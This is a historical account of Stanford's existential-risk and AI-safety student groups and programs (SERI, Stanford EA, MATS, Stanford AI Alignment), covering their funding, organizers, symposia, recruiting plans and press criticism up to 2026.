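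SERI and Stanford EA overlapped so much in these years that it is hard to say which deserves credit for what. One of SERI's reading groups covered *The Precipice*, which Stanford EA's members were also reading together. Jeyapragasan cited a student who had run much of SERI's 2021 summer program as one example of what new members of Stanford EA's board could do.

### What the faculty provided

By 2022 Jeyapragasan was SERI's program director and its only full-time employee. Student organizers did most of the remaining work. He told 80,000 Hours that the professors taught the course, set high-level strategy and handled administration.

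Stanford employed Jeyapragasan, which takes far more institutional backing than registering a student club. Early members of Stanford EA had spent over two years trying to get the university to recognize their group. Luby and Edwards were both affiliated with CISAC, which gave SERI an official home in an established center for security research. Founders Pledge cited the credibility of CISAC and Stanford, and their ability to bring experts together, as reasons to give. Faculty could also mentor students, though postdocs and people from industry did too.

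The students had time that the professors lacked, and they knew people in the EA movement who could advise them, speak or apply. They were also willing to try things on a large scale sooner than a new academic program probably would have. Jeyapragasan thought it remarkable that students who had been involved in EA for about a year had set up one of the few programs of its kind.

However, the arrangement had a weakness because undergraduates leave, and SERI had only one full-time employee to keep things going when they did. Jeyapragasan expected to hire more staff, and SERI had just held a recruitment round for postdocs.

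### SERI now

Postdocs and other researchers have since made SERI more academic. The Luby Lab, which partners with SERI, lists 14 selected publications from 2024 and 2025 on its *Existential Risks* page. They include a study of how language models might escalate military crises, several papers on how one disaster can set off another, and the proceedings of SERI's 2024 conference.

The summer fellowship has become more of a Stanford program too. The 2022 fellowship was planned for Berkeley and was open to applicants from outside Stanford. By 2025 only Stanford students could apply, according to Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. For 2026 CISAC offered $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time work on campus, with a desk in Encina Hall, weekly seminars and a final poster. The university's application system showed 164 active applications after the deadline. This is well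 short of the interest that the 2020 figures imply, but far more than Stanford EA's own membership at the time.

SERI also holds a one-day symposium each spring. The 2025 event, on 4 April, was about how global risks interact with the policies meant to reduce them, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025*. It was free, with 180 in-person places and a live stream.

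The next was on 3 April 2026, and the agenda in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists 18 speakers. Eight were from Stanford, counting the Hoover Institution, a policy institute on campus. Most of the others came from UC Berkeley, the RAND Corporation, a national laboratory and biosecurity organizations. Russell opened the day, and Gottemoeller, now at CISAC, spoke in the next session. Sessions covered weapons of mass destruction, AI and geopolitics, energy, biodefense, the effects of AI on society, and public attitudes to strategic risks. No speaker represented an EA group. Students showed posters over lunch, when campus clubs could also set up tables.

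Luby closed the 2026 symposium for SERI. Edwards was a co-director at the start and still is, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page. Jeyapragasan has moved to Civitech, where he works on strengthening democracy, according to Stanford EA.

SERI seems to depend very little on the student group today. The group was only restarting in the fall of 2025, months after SERI had held a full-day symposium, so its few organizers could hardly have been doing the work that a much larger team did in 2021. The agenda doesn't show who booked the rooms or invited the speakers, so individual members may still be volunteering.

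SERI still looks to the wider movement for an audience. Posts on the EA Forum advertised both symposia, *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* in 2025 and *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* in 2026. It may also still rely on the movement's money, although the $1.5 million grant was meant to last only two years. It depends more obviously on Luby and Edwards, who have led it from the beginning. It will eventually need to replace them, just as the student group has to keep replacing its presidents.

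## The move toward AI and the separate alignment group

Stanford EA was holding events about AI before Jeyapragasan rebuilt it. Probably in 2019, it organized a seminar series on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It scheduled nine speakers and two group strategy exercises between 24 April and 5 August. The schedule gives no year, but Eric Drexler's talk has the same title as a report he published in January 2019, and the pandemic would have ruled out meeting in campus rooms a year later.

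The speakers came from most of the places then working on the problem, including OpenAI, DeepMind and UC Berkeley. Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke on "Comprehensive AI Services", his view of advanced AI as many specialized services rather than one all-purpose agent. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covered "embedded agency", or how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. Beth Barnes of OpenAI presented a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

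This was a lot for a group with effectively one organizer. The contact for the series was Nate Thomas, who later co-founded the AI safety lab Redwood Research and became chief executive of Constellation, a research center for the field, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. His seminar makes CEA's description of several busy leaders more believable. But talks this technical may have drawn mostly people who were already convinced, so they may not have brought in new members.

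Dorsa Sadigh, a computer science professor, ran another AI safety seminar at Stanford around the same time, which is easy to confuse with the student group's. She was already teaching it for credit in spring 2018. Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018) lists a program that leaned toward self-driving cars and methods for proving that a system will behave correctly, though Paul Christiano of OpenAI and a California Supreme Court justice spoke about longer-term problems. In January 2020 the seminar received $6,500 for speakers' travel, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar*. Sadigh doesn't appear on the student group's schedule, and neither her course page nor the grant record mentions the group. The two seminars were probably separate, although some students may well have attended both.

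### More AI on the calendar

In 2020, new members were still taking up a range of causes. By December, graduates of the intro fellowship had started an introductory AI safety reading group, but kuhanj listed it alongside a reading group on environmentalism and new chapters focused on alternative proteins and global development.

The core members were already leaning toward longtermism by 2021. Jeyapragasan thought they were all planning their careers mainly around EA considerations or what would most improve the long-term future. He didn't separate the two, so they weren't necessarily all longtermists, and most were also vegan. But he was telling organizers elsewhere that longtermist work had plenty of money and too few dedicated people. That was a strong reason to go into it for a student choosing a career by how much good an extra person could do.

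Over the next year, the group's events shifted toward AI. Mukobi lists AI speakers at the open Monday dinners, a watch party for Rob Miles's AI safety videos, and "one and a half alignment-focused retreats". The group also held a weekend on ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. In spring 2022 it ran a local reading group using AGI Safety Fundamentals, a standard course on alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

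Mukobi was worried about animal farming when he first heard that AI might wipe out humanity, and he found the idea hard to believe. He then joined Stanford EA, and by 2022 progress in AI had made the warnings seem much more plausible to him, according to a Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023.

### MATS

In the fall of 2021, while the student group was adding AI events, SERI began a trial of the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars program, or MATS, to get more people working on alignment theory. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, who had both worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research, ran the trial. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was the only mentor. According to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each participant finished by choosing an existing piece of research, usually a forum post, and writing a clearer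 and fuller version of it. SERI expected 10 to 15 of these rewrites.

Funding grew quickly. According to Open Philanthropy, three grants totaling $195,000 supported the collaboration behind the program at the start. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* records just over $1 million for the second round, and Open Philanthropy put another $1.54 million toward the third. The three rounds received about $2.7 million in total, roughly as much as the known grants for the rest of SERI's work.

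The people in charge changed just as quickly. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) invited applications for the summer of 2022 and listed six mentors, with the program now based in Berkeley. By October, when *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) invited applications for the winter, Christian Smith had replaced Oliver Zhang as one of the three announcers.

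MATS is now an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. It says its summer 2026 program, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, was its largest so far. Another cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and produced more than 220 papers, and that 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But MATS selects people who already want to do this work, and some of them would have done it anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thinks it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because Apollo's founders got to know and trust each other there.

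Stanford EA now claims to have "incubated" the program, but strictly speaking SERI did that. SERI ran the trial, and MATS carried SERI's name for its first few rounds. The student group's best claim is through Zhang, who was almost certainly the board member, named only as Oliver, whom Jeyapragasan credited with much of SERI's 2021 summer program. So at least one of the group's organizers helped start MATS.

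But Hubinger's mentoring and Open Philanthropy's money were just as necessary, and other people built the current program. The MATS staff page lists Ryan Kidd and Smith as co-founders. Kidd came from a physics PhD in Queensland and had done independent alignment research for SERI, while Smith had studied at Stanford. The group could accurately say that its members helped start MATS.

### Why the organizers split the group

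In spring 2022, Stanford EA's organizers decided to move most of their AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA). Mukobi explained why in a public plan that summer. He used "alignment" to cover governance and strategy as well as technical research, partly to distinguish the new group from the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

One reason was that EA recruiting was missing people. Cold emails advertising an alignment speaker brought many students to the Monday dinners whom the organizers had never met. Free dinner and an interesting guest will usually attract strangers, so the stronger evidence is that some of them had heard of the intro fellowship and decided not to apply. They were interested in AI but not in EA, or not enough to spend a term on it. *AI Safety University Groups* makes the same case for other campuses, where AI safety reading groups had attracted dozens of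 people, many of whom general EA outreach wouldn't have reached.

Members whose reading did convince them that AI was the most pressing issue in the world didn't have the skills or openings to do anything about it. Meanwhile, some people felt that Stanford EA had become a group about AI with no space for other causes.

A separate group addresses the recruiting problem and the crowding well. It doesn't by itself help students who lack skills, because they need mentors and projects whichever club they belong to. Running two groups also takes more organizers, a drawback that Mukobi's plan barely discusses. He wouldn't recommend his approach to a newer community without an established EA group or at least four part-time alignment organizers. Stanford EA had reportedly been down to one or two active organizers only months before.

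### Soil, roots, trunk and branches

Mukobi drew his plan for SAIA as a tree. He credited much of it to Michael Chen at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies at Harvard, who were testing similar ideas.

The soil was a broad group of students, whom SAIA would reach through mailing lists, other clubs and short announcements at the start of classes. Early in the term, anyone curious could come to an introductory session with free food and books, and sign up for a reading group there. The reading groups, which were the roots or "funnel", would cover either technical alignment or governance. Mukobi expected many students to find out there that they didn't want to work in the field. To avoid losing good people through boredom or forgetfulness, he planned reminders, snacks, and a shared spreadsheet where each reader would post a question after finishing the text.

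Promising students who wanted to continue would become core members and enter the trunk, a "pipeline" of weekly coworking sessions, regular one-to-one talks and their own projects. At this stage Mukobi no longer wanted to filter people out. He promised that organizers would do everything they could to get each core member an impactful job in alignment. The branches were the alumni and professionals those students would join, who would ideally come back as mentors.

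He also worked out roughly what one organizer could do in ten hours a week:

| Weekly work | Hours | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two reading groups of eight | 4 | 16 readers |
| Five half-hour one-to-one talks | 2.5 | 5 core members |
| One event | 3.5 | The whole group |

Four organizers could therefore support 64 readers and 20 core members. This assumes four events a week, which is surely more than a student group needs. If the organizers shared one event, they would save 10.5 hours, enough for 21 more talks, bringing the total to about 40 core members. But the estimate leaves out recruiting and most of the preparation, and Mukobi said that most of the critical work came before term.

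The bigger difficulty with recruiting very widely is that core members stay after each quarter's readers finish, so the core places can fill quickly. If a third of the 64 readers wanted to continue, they would fill all 20 core places after the first quarter, and the next quarter's readers couldn't join until a core member graduated or more organizers turned up.

By mid-2023, 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussions, according to the Anchorage Daily News. If they came in two rounds of about 50, roughly three organizers could have handled them at Mukobi's rate, so the reading groups seem to have worked at about the scale he imagined. But his main measure of success was how many students took up impactful alignment careers because of SAIA, which is a much higher bar than finishing a reading group.

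In a note added to the plan on 15 June 2023, Mukobi wrote that the first academic year had been quite successful but had "diverged significantly" from some of what he had written. One visible addition was course credit for the introductory seminar. He had also hoped to attach SAIA to SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety and benefit from their reputation. That apparently happened, since SERI was sponsoring a student group on AI safety by 2023.

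He also considered whether SAIA might do harm by training people who would go on to make AI more powerful. He argued that it would do more good than harm even if it produced as many of these capabilities researchers as safety researchers. Far more people already worked on capabilities, so one more would matter less than one more safety researcher, and only a small part of capabilities work was likely to bring AGI sooner. The argument is weaker if SAIA's recruits are exceptional rather than ordinary researchers, and Mukobi was hoping to find exceptional people.

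### The Washington Post's criticisms

In July 2023 the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's article about AI safety on elite campuses, with Stanford as the main example. Tiku described a movement in which wealthy donors were recruiting students to put the fight against rogue AI ahead of other threats. She wrote that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent for the movement, and that its new university fellowship could pay a student leader up to $80,000 a year.

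Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments on *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). He wrote that the half-billion figure was about right but covered all of the funder's AI spending over eight years, counting EA and existential risk work as partly about AI. He said less than 5% of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, and that only someone taking a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000. The typical budget he gave for one American group comes to about $7,500, mostly for food, books and an annual retreat.

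Without the correction, a reader of the article could easily have pictured hundreds of millions of dollars going to student clubs. Still, 5% of half a billion dollars is $25 million, and the worry about influence doesn't depend only on the total. At Stanford, Open Philanthropy had also paid for the professors' initiative, the early rounds of MATS and the travel costs of Sadigh's speakers. A student could come across AI safety in several places on campus, all of them supported by Open Philanthropy.

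Tiku also quoted Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, who said that "the conversation is just hijacked". Gebru and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, agreed that those harms deserved a robust response, but thought they came from the same root problem, AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intend. His organization had focused on the more speculative risks partly because few others would. Gertler compared the debate to the one over climate change, where nobody treats concern about future sea levels as a distraction from today's storms.

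These replies show that a person can consistently care about both, but Gebru's complaint was closer to the point that attention and talent are limited, which the replies don't rebut. A student who spends a year on alignment probably isn't spending it on mortgage algorithms. That student might not have worked on them otherwise, though. Mukobi guessed that the students he was missing mostly went into finance, tech and consulting.

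The criticism most relevant to how students were learning the subject came from Paul Edwards, SERI's co-director. He found the movement's online writing very readable and saw that comments worked as a kind of peer review, since authors revised their posts in response. But he thought this process skipped expert vetting. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he said. Mukobi's plan gives his view some support. In it, Mukobi told organizers to avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors" until SAIA had a better reputation, but also encouraged members to publish at mainstream machine learning conferences. MATS, at least, has moved in that direction. Its first participants rewrote forum posts, whereas a paper from the 2023 program won an award at a leading conference on language processing.

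When Tiku told Mukobi that some people considered the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern. SAIA had stopped giving away *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, after an old racist message by Bostrom came to light. Mukobi saw the message as Bostrom's failure, not the movement's. In September 2022, he had left EA and longtermism out of his recruiting email to Stanford students. The omission fits the reason for splitting the groups, but it meant a student could sign up for the seminar without knowing where it came from.

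### Two professors and a manifesto

Edwards and Stephen Luby had taught the extinction course together for years but disagreed about AI, its newest subject. Luby seemed to find the case for AI risk persuasive and had reordered his AI lessons so that students would see the danger as imminent. He said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. Edwards thought climate change was the bigger threat. When asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered, "Not happening," because too many humans were in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. But because of ChatGPT, he had come to think there should be room to think about AI safety, and he was pleased to report that a postdoc would soon teach alignment as a regular Stanford class.

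Progress since then has favored Luby's view. AI agents now do long tasks with little supervision, so fewer humans are already in the loop than Edwards was counting on, and AI has solved scientific problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Some of the movement's critics treated very capable AI as science fiction in 2023, which is no longer reasonable. But powerful AI could arrive quickly and still turn out to be controllable. Faster progress also doesn't show whether SAIA's reading groups made anyone safer, and it makes the present-day harms that Gebru raised more pressing too.

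Stanford EA's current manifesto lists AI first among technologies that are changing the world, ahead of biotechnology, space and energy. AI safety and governance also come first among its six examples of pressing problems. The others are biosecurity, global catastrophic risks such as nuclear war, global health and development, animal welfare, and the design of institutions that can last for centuries. The order may not be a ranking, but most of the list is about preventing catastrophes or shaping the distant future. The group's programs are broader than this suggests, and none is currently only about AI, which is roughly what the organizers wanted when they split off SAIA.

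Global health has only one line in the manifesto's list of problems, yet the manifesto uses it to show what effective altruism has achieved. The manifesto credits GiveWell, which recommends charities, with moving $2.6 billion to well-tested programs and preventing an estimated 340,000 deaths. The achievement it cites for AI safety is that every major lab now treats the field as a research priority.
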